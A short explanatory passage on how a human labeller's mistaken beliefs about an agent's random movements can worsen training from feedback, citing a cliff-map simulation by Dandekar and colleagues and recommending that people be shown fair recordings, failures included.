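The same thing could happen if Ines were training a computer-controlled companion. She might prefer the cliff path because it is quicker, but still tell the companion to go round if she thinks it will fall. A researcher who concluded from her answer that she dislikes cliffs would be wrong about her goal.

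A labeller's mistaken beliefs about the agent can also make training worse. Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a small map with cliffs, and a labeller who judged routes by how often she expected the agent to move at random. When the agent never moved at random, it scored 7.92 on average if the labeller expected this, and 3.47 if she expected random moves half the time. When the agent moved at random half the time, it scored −7.36 if her expectations were accurate and −8.45 if she expected no random moves. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, it scored higher if she expected no random moves (3.11) than if her expectations were accurate (1.47).

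The researchers suggest showing people recordings of how the machine currently behaves before asking what it should do. The recordings have to be a fair sample, including failures. If a company showed Ines only the companion's best runs, she might approve of it taking the cliff path without knowing that it regularly falls off.
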